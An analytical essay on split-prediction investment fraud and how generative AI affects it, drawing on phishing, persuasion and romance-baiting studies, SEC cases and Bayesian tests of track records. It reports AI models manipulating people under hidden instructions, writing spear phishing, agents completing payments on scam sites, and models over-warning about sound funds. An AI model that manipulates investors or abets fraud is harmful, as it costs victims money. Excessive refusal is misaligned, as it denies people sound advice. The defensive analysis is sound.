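Editing an image is even simpler. In June 2026 a list of World Cup predictions spread on X with the correct score for Mexico's match against South Africa, 2–0. Thompson (2026), in *EDITED Screenshot Of World Cup Predictions Was Altered To Correct One Score*, compared the list with the TikTok video it came from, where the prediction was 3–1. The original video was enough to expose the edit. This evidence doesn't show that the forecaster was responsible, since anyone who had seen the video could have altered the screenshot.

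### Small gains before a large loss

A victim may also watch the record being made and earn money from it. In June 2024 South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (2024) issued a consumer alert about chat rooms that recommended foreign shares. The fraud goes like this:

1. People who have left a phone number on an investment advertisement or video receive an invitation to a group chat.
2. Someone there poses as a famous investment expert, such as the fund manager Peter Lynch, and recommends a small, little-known foreign stock.
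3. Members buy and sell as instructed between one and four times, and make a small profit.
4. The supposed expert tells them that larger profits require larger investments, and urges them to put in everything they have.
5. Right after the last purchase, the share price falls by more than 80%.

The regulator said that the shares had usually been listed for less than six months and traded little, which makes their prices easy to move. The members' buying pushes the price up, and the organizers sell their shares at the higher price. When members complain, the organizers blame an attack by short sellers, who profit when a price falls, and then close the chat or remove the members.

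The early gains can be real and still mislead if the member invests much more in a later trade. Suppose a member makes 5% on each of four $1,000 trades, then invests $50,000 in a fifth and loses 80% of it. The member is down $39,800 overall, even though the adviser was right on four of the five trades.

The split-prediction scheme must start with 16 people for each one who receives four correct yes-or-no predictions. In the chat room, every member can have a perfect record until the final trade. Comparing notes doesn't help members detect the fraud, because they will all report making money and there may be nobody who was dropped after a wrong prediction.

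### Differences from the split-prediction scheme

The sellers in the newsletter cases could make money even when their predictions were wrong. The Hunters were paid by subscribers and promoters. The FTC alleged that RagingBull's founders and many of WealthPress's experts made their money from subscriptions. An investor can therefore check a seller's claims by asking for the seller's own account statements, covering every trade and every year. Such statements would have contradicted RagingBull's advertising, and many of the trades WealthPress's experts described would have been missing from theirs.

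These sellers also generally made the same claim to everyone, so a single piece of evidence, such as the launch date of Blitz Alerts, could disprove it for all their customers. In the split-prediction scheme, only the people the sender has dropped have such evidence.

The closest match is in an article on betting scams from AARP, the American organization for older people. Leslie K. Harris, the marketing director of a Colorado casino, told AARP that a fraudster sells the same bet "with different outcomes to hundreds of people". The seller tells those who lose that this is just how sport goes. If they persist, the seller bans them or tricks them into paying again for supposedly better forecasts. The seller therefore also makes money from the losers, whom the letter writer would have dropped. The customers receive opposite picks, as the Lombardi Sports Wire's did. However, Harris named no case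 and did not describe further rounds with the winners.

The SEC's general warning, *Investment Newsletters Used as Tools for Fraud* (2014), lists five kinds of fraud, including false performance claims and pump-and-dump schemes, but none involves sending different predictions to different subscribers.

This is only weak evidence that newsletters never do it. Hulbert subscribed anonymously, so he was treated like an ordinary customer, but if an editor had divided the mailing list, a single subscription would have shown him only one set of predictions. To detect a split, an investigator would need at least two subscriptions under names that the seller can't connect, and would have to compare the predictions before the results are known.

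## Estimating what generative AI changes

A split-prediction scheme loses the half of its audience that received the wrong prediction each time, and some of the other half stop reading too. Generative AI can't change that first loss, but it might keep more of the remaining readers interested or let one sender handle a longer list. Defenders can estimate how much this matters by roughly quantifying each part of the scheme.

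### A model of retention and cost

Suppose a sender starts with N people, and a share r of those who receive a correct prediction keep reading. After k rounds,

N(r/2)^k

people remain, and the sender has sent

M = N(1 − (r/2)^k) / (1 − r/2)

messages. The table gives the results for 100,000 people and six rounds. The values of r are assumptions, because there is no confirmed case from which to measure it. The cost column uses the upper end of an estimate in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which put the price of generating one personally tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004.

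| Share who keep reading (assumed) | People left after six rounds | Messages sent | Cost of writing them with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,563 | 197,000 | $790 |
| 80% | 410 | 166,000 | $660 |
| 50% | 24 | 133,000 | $530 |
| 30% | 1 | 118,000 | $470 |

The sender's income also depends on conversion, the share of the remaining people who pay. If 10% of them pay $500 each, the sender collects about $1,200 when r is 50% and $20,500 when r is 80%. If messages cost nothing to write, the sender would save less than $700 in either case, so keeping people interested matters far more than reducing the cost of writing.

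Even 50% may be too high for the first message from a stranger. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 7,225 students received imitation phishing emails. On average, 13.3% clicked the link, and the most successful message, a threat about course registration, had a click rate of 37.3%. These rates give a rough idea of how many people respond to unexpected email, although clicking a link is not the same as waiting for another prediction. If 13.3% keep reading after the first correct prediction and 80% after each of the next five, 68 people remain instead of 410.

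The last term is the risk of exposure, which grows faster than the list. Ten times as many recipients form about a hundred times as many pairs, and after the first prediction half of those pairs have received opposite messages. If one in a billion of these opposite pairs compares messages, and a single comparison ends the scheme, the chance of exposure is about 2.5% with 10,000 recipients and 92% with 100,000. At an r of 80%, the longer list would then bring in less on average (about $1,700) than the shorter one ($2,000).

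The one-in-a-billion figure is a guess, and two people who notice a contradiction may delete both emails. But people who know each other pass on warnings. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study that sent employees fake phishing emails throughout 2024, divided the employees into 30 groups partly to stop colleagues from alerting one another.

### Individual wording

The letter scheme needs only two texts per round, so AI saves the sender little work unless every recipient gets a different message. Phishing experiments are the closest test of whether wording each message individually would help.

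For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people recruited mainly around universities. In the group sent an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that AI wrote using what it had found online about each person, 54% for an email written by human experts, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the two-point difference is less than one person. All the participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click.

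The experts sent their whole group the same email, an invitation to join a research project. The AI researched each recipient separately, but its emails did no better than theirs. This is good evidence that AI can match a skilled writer, but it is no evidence that messages tailored to each person work better than one message that suits the audience.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge about eight simulated phishing emails each. An AI model had written the emails with four levels of personal detail. The lowest level named only the person's workplace, while the highest also included their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that people said they would open the link, so the odds roughly doubled between the lowest level and the highest. But participants said that wrong or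 vague details made them suspicious.

The participants knew that the emails were fake and only stated what they intended to do, so real clicks could differ. Among people who did not intend to click, those who saw more personal detail were less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. If recipients of predictions behaved the same way, wording tailored to each recipient would leave investigators with fewer complaints.

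Personal information does much less to change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which AI models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person added an average of 0.43 percentage points to its effect, while the leading models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points.

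These results are consistent if personal details make a stranger's message look legitimate but add little to its argument. In a split-prediction scheme, personal details would then help mainly in the first round, because by the third, two correct predictions already give the recipient a reason to keep reading.

### Sustained conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI chats changed opinions more than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, only 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained, which is a drawback for a fraud that has to wait for real events.

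Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a financial version of this comparison as part of nine experiments on finance, health and public policy, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. About two-thirds then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favor one fund, and the others read cards slanted the same way.

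People in the chats were more likely to switch to the favored fund and to stake a real bonus of about $1 on their choice. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, made no significant difference to either result. A defender who looks only for obvious pressure could therefore miss a persuasive conversation.

The experiment did not compare AI with a human salesperson, and people may risk $1 much more readily than their savings. AI did least well in the health task, and the Indian results usually differed from the British and American ones, so one experiment is a poor guide to how investors elsewhere would react.

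The experiment closest to a long fraud concerns romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending someone before steering them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat by text for seven days with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46%) agreed to the AI's request and about four (18%) to the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI partner more.

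The comparison was not quite even, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending money.

The dropout rate may be more useful for estimating r. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left early, citing lack of time or interest, so 69% stayed for the week. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day and received a small payment. People who never asked for a stranger's predictions have less reason to stay, although they also have less to do. An r of 80% for weekly predictions therefore looks optimistic, even with help from AI.

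### Languages, personas and record-keeping

The clearest evidence that fraudsters already use AI is for language tasks. From late 2024 onward, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside romance-baiting operations, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily, routinely to translate and polish messages. Translation lets a sender reach more people, which increases N. It could also reduce the risk of exposure, since people in different countries are less likely to know each other.

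Invented personas could reduce that risk further. Recipients who compare opposite predictions from what appears to be the same adviser could discover the scheme, but if the predictions come under different names, they see an ordinary disagreement between two advisers. AI makes it easier to write in many voices, but none of these experiments tested whether that would hide that one sender made both predictions. An email provider or platform might still discover that one person controls both accounts. The sender also gives up the benefit of recommendations, because satisfied recipients can't refer friends to an adviser with a single public reputation.

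AI adds almost nothing to tracking the branches. The sender only has to record who gets which prediction in the next round, which a spreadsheet can do. Remembering thousands of separate conversations is much harder without software, but the memory may not have to be perfect. The AI partner in the romance-baiting experiment sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and an apology for being forgetful was enough.

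### What the conversations would cost

Falling AI prices matter little for short messages, which are already cheap, but they could matter for sustained conversation. Suppose the sender makes weekly predictions, starts with 100,000 people, and talks to everyone who is still reading. With an r of 80%, there are about 66,000 person-weeks of conversation between the first prediction and the sixth. If the AI sends each person 100 messages a week at $0.004 each, the conversations cost about $26,400, more than the $20,500 the sender takes in under the earlier assumptions.

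Human staff would struggle to chat with this many recipients. Workers in romance-baiting operations handle dozens of chats at once. At 50 chats per worker, the sender would need 800 workers to chat with the 40,000 people still reading after the first outcome.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of advanced science fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, and after two years it slows to 4.7-fold a year.

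If the price of conversation fell at these rates, the $26,400 bill would drop to between about $2,000 and $5,600 in a year, well below the assumed income. The range could be wider, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly price decline from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. All these estimates are based on the cost of passing tests, and the cost of a convincing week of conversation may not fall at the same rate.

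People inside romance-baiting operations told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Those interviews ended in 2025, so the comparison may have changed. Senders must also pay for contact lists and accounts, which AI may not make cheaper.

### Why a fake trading screen may work better

Lowering the cost of talking to victims also helps other investment frauds, some of which lose fewer potential victims. In romance-baiting, the scammer directs the victim to a trading site that displays invented profits. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a team leader had said a replica site cost a little over $200. Even ten times this secondhand figure would be small compared with the losses, which often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim.

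A fake site can show a profit to everyone, so the number of people who remain after k rounds is

N·r^k

instead of N(r/2)^k. After six rounds, this is 64 times as many people for any value of r. Starting with 100,000, the fake site keeps about 1,560 people when r is 50% and 26,200 when r is 80%. A split-prediction scheme would earn as much only if each person it kept were worth 64 times more.

The fake site can also show a profit whenever the scammer wants, while six weekly predictions take more than a month to come true, and AI can't make markets move or matches finish any sooner. The delay matters less to scammers who already spend weeks or months building trust, but it still gives people time to lose interest. A longer list of targets also adds no risk of contradictions for the fake site, because victims who compare notes all report profits, as in the South Korean chat rooms.

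The split-prediction scheme has the advantage that its predictions are real. A victim who compares each dated message with published prices will find that the adviser was right. Similar checks might expose a fake site, for example if its prices don't match the market or the company has no license. Withdrawing a little money is a weaker test because scammers often pay small withdrawals to build confidence.

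The value of this advantage depends on how often victims check, which none of the experiments measured. If few do, a fake site is a much better fraud than split predictions, and AI does not change that because it can supply the conversation for both. AI is therefore likely to add more to fake-platform fraud than to split predictions. But AI assistants could make checking routine, which would shift the balance toward split predictions.

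### AI assistants as a defense

AI assistants already give better warnings about investment fraud than most acquaintances would. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, presented seven AI models with 12 investments, half of them fraudulent, in 3,360 conversations. For comparison, 1,201 American adults gave advice on the same investments. The people endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds in their first answers, and the models endorsed none. When the investor argued back, the models switched to endorsing an investment in 9 of 3,350 responses.

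The models also endorsed sound investments (ordinary index and bond funds) only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Investors who hear too many warnings may start to ignore them. GPT-4o mini, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, gave much weaker fraud warnings when the investor pushed back.

The models' warnings were mildest when the returns were statistically implausible but nothing else was obviously wrong, a weakness more relevant to false track records. A split-prediction record could be even harder for the models to flag, because six correct predictions are possible and each would prove accurate if checked. Powdthavee did not test such a record.

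An AI assistant may also go along with a scam that it would identify if asked. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave AI agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying something. Depending on the model, the agents went ahead with the payment or other harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 88% to 100% of the scam sites and wrongly flagged no more than 9% of the legitimate ones. A one-sentence warning reduced the mistakes during tasks but also made the agents less likely to finish legitimate tasks.

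Heiding and colleagues found something similar with email. Models detected phishing better when asked whether a message was suspicious than when asked what it was for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, although the test included only 18 legitimate emails.

All these tests gave the AI something suspicious to find. The messages one person receives in a split-prediction scheme may contain nothing suspicious, because the evidence is the opposite predictions sent to other people. An investor who asks an assistant to check six correct predictions could therefore end up trusting the adviser more. The investor would do better to tell the assistant that the adviser made contact unprompted, and to ask whether other people could have received the opposite predictions.

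Automatic filters that check one message at a time have the same limitation. Gressel and colleagues tested filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters correctly identified none of them, because the messages looked friendly. A prediction that an index will rise looks just as harmless. To detect the scheme, an email provider would have to notice that the same sender had told other people the index would fall.

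## What AI-assisted investment frauds have done so far

Since late 2025, a security company and several regulators have described investment frauds that involve AI in some way. Most of these frauds use fake trading screens, the method that looked cheaper than split predictions. The fraudsters may use AI to write messages or make videos, or they may simply tell investors that an AI system picks the trades. That claim requires no AI, and news reports often don't distinguish between the two uses.

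### The OPCOPRO chat groups

The most detailed account concerns OPCOPRO, a supposed American trading company. The cybersecurity company Check Point published it in January 2026, about an operation that had begun the previous October. The fraud went like this:

1. People received a text message that appeared to come from a well-known financial firm and promised a return of more than 70% on a stock. Others arrived through Google ads or Telegram.
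2. A link took them to a WhatsApp group with about 90 apparent members, who chatted in fluent Hebrew.
3. Two supposed experts answered questions and posted market commentary, reports under the names of well-known banks, and a daily list of profitable trades. Members responded with enthusiasm, and some wrote privately to newcomers about their own profits.
4. After several weeks, the experts offered access to an AI trading platform that could supposedly return 370% to 700% within a few months.
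5. Victims installed an app from Google's or Apple's official store, uploaded identity documents, and sent money or cryptocurrency.

The app displayed a web page from a server that the operators controlled and contained no trading software, so they could show a customer any balance, chart or profit they liked. This design also left no malicious code in the app for a store's reviewers to find. Google had removed the app by the time Check Point published its report, but Apple had not.

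The operators supported the company's story with several near-identical websites, press releases on distribution sites that check very little, and US registration papers. Companies fill in these papers themselves, and they gave OPCOPRO no permission to trade. Anyone could have looked up the websites' addresses and found that they all dated from August 2025 or later.

### Two signs that the trades were invented

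The group reported its trades only after the stock market had closed, too late for members to copy them. It also reported a trade in the drug company Viatris (VTRS) at a price the stock never reached that day, so its daily list was a fabricated record.

Readers can check a claimed price against the stock's high and low for that day, which are free to look up. A price outside that range is strong evidence of invention, but a price within it proves little, as the WealthPress case showed.

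The timing is harder to fake, because the operators would have to post each trade before the price moved, and some of those trades would then lose money. Honest traders also post summaries at the end of the day, so a late report does not prove fraud. But a newcomer can ask for the next few trades in advance and write down how they turn out.

Reporting trades late also removes the need for a huge starting audience, because the operators could show everyone in the group the same daily wins.

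### What Check Point saw and what it inferred

Check Point's researchers examined the app, read the chats and looked up the members. The members' phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet phone services. Their profile pictures appeared nowhere else online, and their messages were alike in structure, timing and tone. This is good evidence that most of the group was fake and centrally controlled, but it does not establish whether people or software wrote the messages.

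In Check Point's assessment, the operators had used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some Hebrew messages contained stray Arabic or English words. The members made no typing errors, used no slang and replied instantly.

These signs suggest software, but a person pasting in text from a translation or AI tool would produce the same stray words and polished sentences. Workers in romance-baiting operations told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT in much this way. The instant replies are better evidence of automation, although a prepared script could also produce them. Check Point treats the false trade details as another sign of AI, but people also invent prices.

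The fraud could spread further if AI ran the fake members without supervision, because the operators could then open another group for little more than the price of its messages. If workers pasted in the text, each new group would take more of their time.

Elsewhere in its report, Check Point calls the operation "fully synthetic" without qualification. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* then stated as fact that the group members were AI-generated. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud*, which is marked as AI-generated, also relies on Check Point, so all three publications are based on one investigation.

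Check Point also sells Harmony Mobile, a phone security product that it promotes in the report, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as new and severe. Its technical findings are easier to trust than its conclusions about AI, because it published the web addresses and the apps' digital fingerprints for others to check. It did not say how many victims there were or how much they lost in total.

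### AI in the SEC's complaints

The table covers five similar fraud cases that the US SEC brought between December 2025 and November 2026. The SEC's figures are all allegations. The two right-hand columns separate what investors heard about AI from what AI reportedly did.

| Case | Alleged takings or losses | AI in the sales pitch | AI in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin and six other entities (December 2025) | At least $14 million | Investment tips from AI | Deepfake videos in advertisements |
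| Cryptoaiml (September 2026) | About $12.5 million | Trading signals with "98%" accuracy | None described |
| TSAI (September 2026) | More than $2.5 million | Trading bots for rent | None described |
| BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange (October 2026) | More than $130 million | Trading signals with 99.6% accuracy | None described |
| Eight Colorado entities (November 2026) | At least $37 million | None described | None described |

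Morocoin is the only one of the five cases that clearly involved AI. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that many of the advertisements used deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitated prominent financial professionals. The advertisements led to WhatsApp "investment clubs" with fake professors and tips described as AI-generated. It is less clear whether AI produced the tips, since calling them AI-generated is also a way to sell them. According to the SEC, the trading platforms were fake and no trading took place on them.

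In the Cryptoaiml case, the fraudsters allegedly posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community". *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that they copied his biography from the firm's website. They told some members that Citadel would bear up to 90% of their trading risk. More than 300 investors opened accounts and saw their balances grow, but the SEC alleges that nobody traded anything. When investors tried to withdraw their money, they were told that their accounts were "frozen" and that they would have to pay more to unlock them.

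Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) adds that supposed fellow investors in these chats boasted of large gains, as the OPCOPRO members did. The article also covers TSAI, whose customers paid to rent bots that would supposedly use AI to trade for them. The SEC says no trading took place there either. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) puts the combined total for the two cases at $15.3 million or more.

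Fraudsters can sell an AI trading system that does not exist, so they have no system to pay to run. The Hunter twins sold their stock-picking robot in much the same way in 2007, long before chatbots could write a convincing message.

BG Wealth Sharing, the largest of the five, grew by paying people to recruit. *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026) reports that investors could earn commissions and extra trading signals through a 12-level system, in which about 5,000 investors were below one promoter in California. The company promised at least 60% a month, which would turn $1,000 into about $281,000 in a year. Its partner, DSJ Exchange, displayed invented trades and profits. The two returned up to $25 million to investors in what the SEC called "Ponzi-like payments".

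The scheme continued despite public warnings. The Alberta Securities Commission published *ASC warns public about suspected investment scheme called BG Wealth Sharing* (2026) on February 17, and the SEC alleges that the defendants collected more than $130 million between March and mid-June. When the FBI seized one of the company's web addresses in April, the supposed founder told investors that a "Chinese hacker" was to blame. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions (2026) ordered both companies to stop in May, only a few weeks before they shut down.

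The complaint in this case uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order, so searching new federal complaints only for "artificial intelligence" may miss cases like this one.

The Colorado entities allegedly used a series of names. *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme* (Romero, 2026) reports that four posed as investment advisers and four as cryptocurrency platforms, and that each pair disappeared after about six months. People abroad probably ran all of them, according to the SEC press release in Newsfile's *Eight Entities Used Fake Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026). More than 1,500 investors lost an average of about $25,000 each.

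Changing names hides a bad record, just as deleting failed predictions does. Someone searching for complaints about a three-month-old adviser would probably have found none, even though the same people had allegedly been stealing since August 2024. The SEC connected the four pairs by tracing investors' cryptocurrency to shared destinations.

Romero's account of the Colorado complaint does not mention AI, and the other 2026 complaints reportedly mention it only as something the fraudsters advertised. This is weak evidence that the fraudsters did not use AI, because the SEC has to show that investors received false statements, and whether a person or a program wrote them matters little to the charge. The romance-baiting interviews suggest that AI is already routine in this kind of work, so the complaints probably understate its use. But the complaints also show that fraudsters can take large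 sums with methods that do not depend on AI.

### Genuine filings with false contents

Several of these companies used paperwork to look legitimate. Cryptoaiml filed a Form D, a notice that a company is selling securities without registering them, and told investors this made it "certified by the SEC". The executive named on the form does not appear to exist. BG Wealth filed a Form ADV, which investment advisers use to describe their business. The fraudsters also made certificates with the SEC's seal.

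BG Wealth then sent investors to the SEC's websites to look up the filings, which were there because the SEC publishes such forms without approving the companies that file them. Investors who checked the details in the forms would have found that BG Wealth's office was a virtual mailbox, its American phone number was disconnected, and its supposed auditor appeared in no public register of accounting firms.

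The practice goes well beyond these cases. In August 2026 the SEC charged 38 entities with making false statements on Form ADV to pass as legitimate advisers (SEC, *False Forms ADV Filings*, 2026).

### An invented football player in AI search results

AI can also help a fraud that people created without it. In August 2026 police arrested Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Chan, 18, who had allegedly taken more than $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Love pretended to be a wealthy American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, and Chan posed as his financial adviser. The women believed their money would go into investments.

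When investigators searched for Love's name in January 2026, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player", according to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026). Love had posted videos of himself in team clothing and bought followers, likes and views.

The search results supported Love's story and indirectly supported Chan's, because a real football player might well have a financial adviser. The affidavit describes searches by investigators, so it does not establish that any of the women relied on an AI answer before sending money.

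Michael Barrasso, whose company helps financial advisers appear in AI search results, told Cohen that AI search checks whether enough sources agree on a claim, not whether it is true. Jason Friedman, who runs a similar business, said AI search can combine several weak signals into one confident answer. Both men sell services in this market, but their explanation fits what investigators found.

A forecaster could exploit the same weakness by repeating an invented track record on a website, in press releases and on social media. An AI assistant might count the copies as separate sources. OPCOPRO had already published material of this kind. An investor would do better to ask the assistant where each claim first appeared and whether any source is independent of the forecaster.

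Official registers are a better check on identity. Chan was missing from both the SEC's adviser database and BrokerCheck, a public register run by the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. An investor who finds someone in neither should go no further. A listing in the SEC's database is much weaker evidence in a company's favor, as the BG Wealth case shows.

### How common AI-assisted investment fraud is

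In November 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA (2026), reported that 33% of adults believed they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that used AI. In 2025/26, Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 956 reports of investment fraud that mentioned suspected AI, up from 193 in 2024/25, according to Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*.

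The survey measured what people believed, and many of them doubted their own judgment. Only 49% thought they could tell whether AI had made or altered a recording of a well-known person. Some will have mistaken ordinary advertisements for AI, and others will have missed well-made AI. The question about investment promotions also covered honest ones.

The rise from 193 to 956 reports is almost fivefold, but the amount of fraud may have grown much less. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things. For fraud reports, they can be written as

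reports = people exposed × share of them harmed × share of victims who report it as AI.

Suppose, hypothetically, that twice as many people saw AI-assisted promotions in the second year, and that victims became twice as likely to suspect AI and say so. Those two changes would quadruple reports, and the share of exposed people who were harmed would have to rise by only 24% to account for the rest of the increase. Heavy news coverage of AI that year could easily have made victims more likely to mention it.

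Victims' reports are also a poor way to tell whether a fraud used AI. Someone who lost money to a fake trading bot may report an AI scam because the seller talked about AI. Someone who spent weeks chatting with a language model may have thought it was a person and never mention AI. The first mistake inflates the count of AI frauds and the second reduces it, and nobody has measured which is larger.

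The FCA's figure of £28,188 is the average loss across all victims of investment fraud in 2025/26. Multiplying it by the 956 reports would not give the cost of AI-assisted fraud, because its victims may have lost more or less than the average.

Infosecurity Magazine cites an FBI figure of more than $6.5 billion in American losses from investment fraud in a single year. The figure covers only losses the FBI knows about, whether or not AI was involved.

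Among adults under 35 in the FCA survey, 74% were confident that they could identify an AI investment scam, but only 38% would check whether a firm had the regulator's authorization before investing. Among those over 65, 73% would check. Checking authorization doesn't require people to recognize a fake expert or video, which may fool even a confident viewer.

### Whether anyone has seen AI run a split-prediction scheme

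None of these cases shows AI running a split-prediction scheme or helping a person run one. The OPCOPRO group reported its trades after the results were known. Cryptoaiml, TSAI and BG Wealth allegedly showed customers profits from trades that never happened. Fraudsters who can use either method have little reason to send different predictions to different people.

The Colorado case comes closest. Before offering any cryptocurrency, the supposed advisers gave tips on real American stocks. Investors traded these through their own brokerage accounts, so the advisers could not invent the results. If the advisers had sent different tips to different chats and pursued only the investors who made money, each victim would have seen a genuine record of success. Romero's account does not suggest that they did this. They could also have sent everyone the same few tips and relied on some of the stocks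 going up.

A split would be easy to miss here, because people who lost a little on an ordinary stock and left probably wouldn't report a crime. To detect one, investigators would need to compare the tips sent to different chats on the same dates, including chats with people who left early.

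## Testing whether a record could be luck or selection

Most people who have to judge a track record can't see what other recipients were sent. They can still work out how much the record should count for, in four steps:

1. Fix the claim. Write down what the forecaster predicted, by what date, and when the record starts and ends.
2. Find the base rates: how often such predictions come true without skill, and how common skill is among people who make them.
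3. Ask how many attempts lie behind the record, including any the forecaster has not shown.
4. Compute how likely the record would be under skill, luck and selection, and compare the results.

### The claim and its base rates

A prediction that the market is "due for a correction" cannot fail, because it has no date and no size. A testable claim names the event, the deadline and the source that will settle it. Where the record starts also matters, because someone who guesses 100 coin flips has about a 4% chance of getting ten in a row right somewhere in the series, which is 45 times the chance of getting the first ten right.

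The base rate for the event is often not 50%. If an index rises in 70% of the periods in question, someone who always predicts "up" will get ten out of ten right 2.8% of the time, 29 times as often as someone who flips a coin.

The base rate for skill is harder to find, but the available figures are low. In *Finance Is Not Excused*, Bailey and López de Prado (2021) describe their earlier study of 68 market forecasters, whose average accuracy was 48%. A few did well, but the group as a whole showed no significant skill. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) cites an estimate that 0.6% of mutual funds earned more than their risks would explain, while 24% earned less.

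Linnainmaa argues that such estimates are too pessimistic. Funds tend to close after a bad run, which is often partly bad luck, and closing ends the chance that later good luck might even out their records. Linnainmaa estimates the resulting error at about one percentage point a year, but still finds that most managers fail to earn back their costs. A base rate of 0.6% may therefore be too low for fund managers, though it is probably too high for strangers who send unsolicited predictions.

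### Ten correct predictions shown afterwards

Suppose a stranger shows an investor ten correct yes-or-no predictions, all dated before the events. One explanation is that he is an honest forecaster who is right 60% of the time, which would be an impressive rate for market predictions. The chance that such a forecaster gets ten out of ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006.

The other explanation is selection, in which the stranger covered every outcome, waited for the results and kept only the predictions that came true. He would then have a perfect list every time, so its probability is 1, compared with 0.006 if he had skill. The list is therefore about 165 times as likely under selection as under skill.

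The investor can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, by multiplying this ratio by the odds she would have given beforehand. Even if she had thought an honest, skilled forecaster was ten times as likely as a selective one, the chance of selection would now be 94%.

A better forecaster would narrow the gap, but even someone who is right 90% of the time gets ten out of ten only about 35% of the time, so the list still favors selection over skill by about 3 to 1. If the seller could have covered every outcome, anything he shows afterwards can be evidence against plain luck but not evidence for skill over selection.

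### Ten correct predictions watched from the first message

Now suppose the investor received the ten predictions by email, one at a time, and noted each of them from the first. In a split-prediction scheme with 1,024 recipients, the chance that this investor would be the one left with a perfect record was only 1 in 1,024. The 60% forecaster would have given her ten correct predictions with the same probability as before, 0.006. The run now favors skill by

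0.6^10 / 0.5^10 = 1.2^10 ≈ 6 to 1.

Whether 6 to 1 is enough depends on how common skill is among strangers who send such emails. If one in 100 is a 60% forecaster and the rest are guessing or splitting, the chance that this one has skill rises from 1% to 6%. If one in ten is skilled, it rises from 10% to 41%. Skill becomes more likely than not only if at least one in seven has it.

Even these figures may overstate the chance that the sender is skilled, because someone running a split-prediction scheme writes to so many people. Suppose one skilled forecaster writes to ten people and one splitter writes to 1,024. Half the senders are skilled, but the splitter sends 99% of the first emails. After ten correct predictions, the chance that a recipient is dealing with the skilled forecaster is still only about 6%.

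The two cases differ in when the record was chosen. The person who shows a list afterwards chose it after he knew the results, so the investor would have seen a perfect list whatever happened. The investor who watched from the first email was on the mailing list before any result was known, and could easily have received a wrong prediction. Someone on the mailing list was certain to get ten correct predictions, but she was unlikely to be that person.

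The same emails can therefore be stronger evidence for one person than for another. If the investor forwards her ten emails to a journalist, he should treat them as a list shown after the outcomes were known. She contacted him because the predictions she received were correct, and he would never have heard from the other 1,023 recipients. The same applies to someone whose friend recommends an adviser after a good run.

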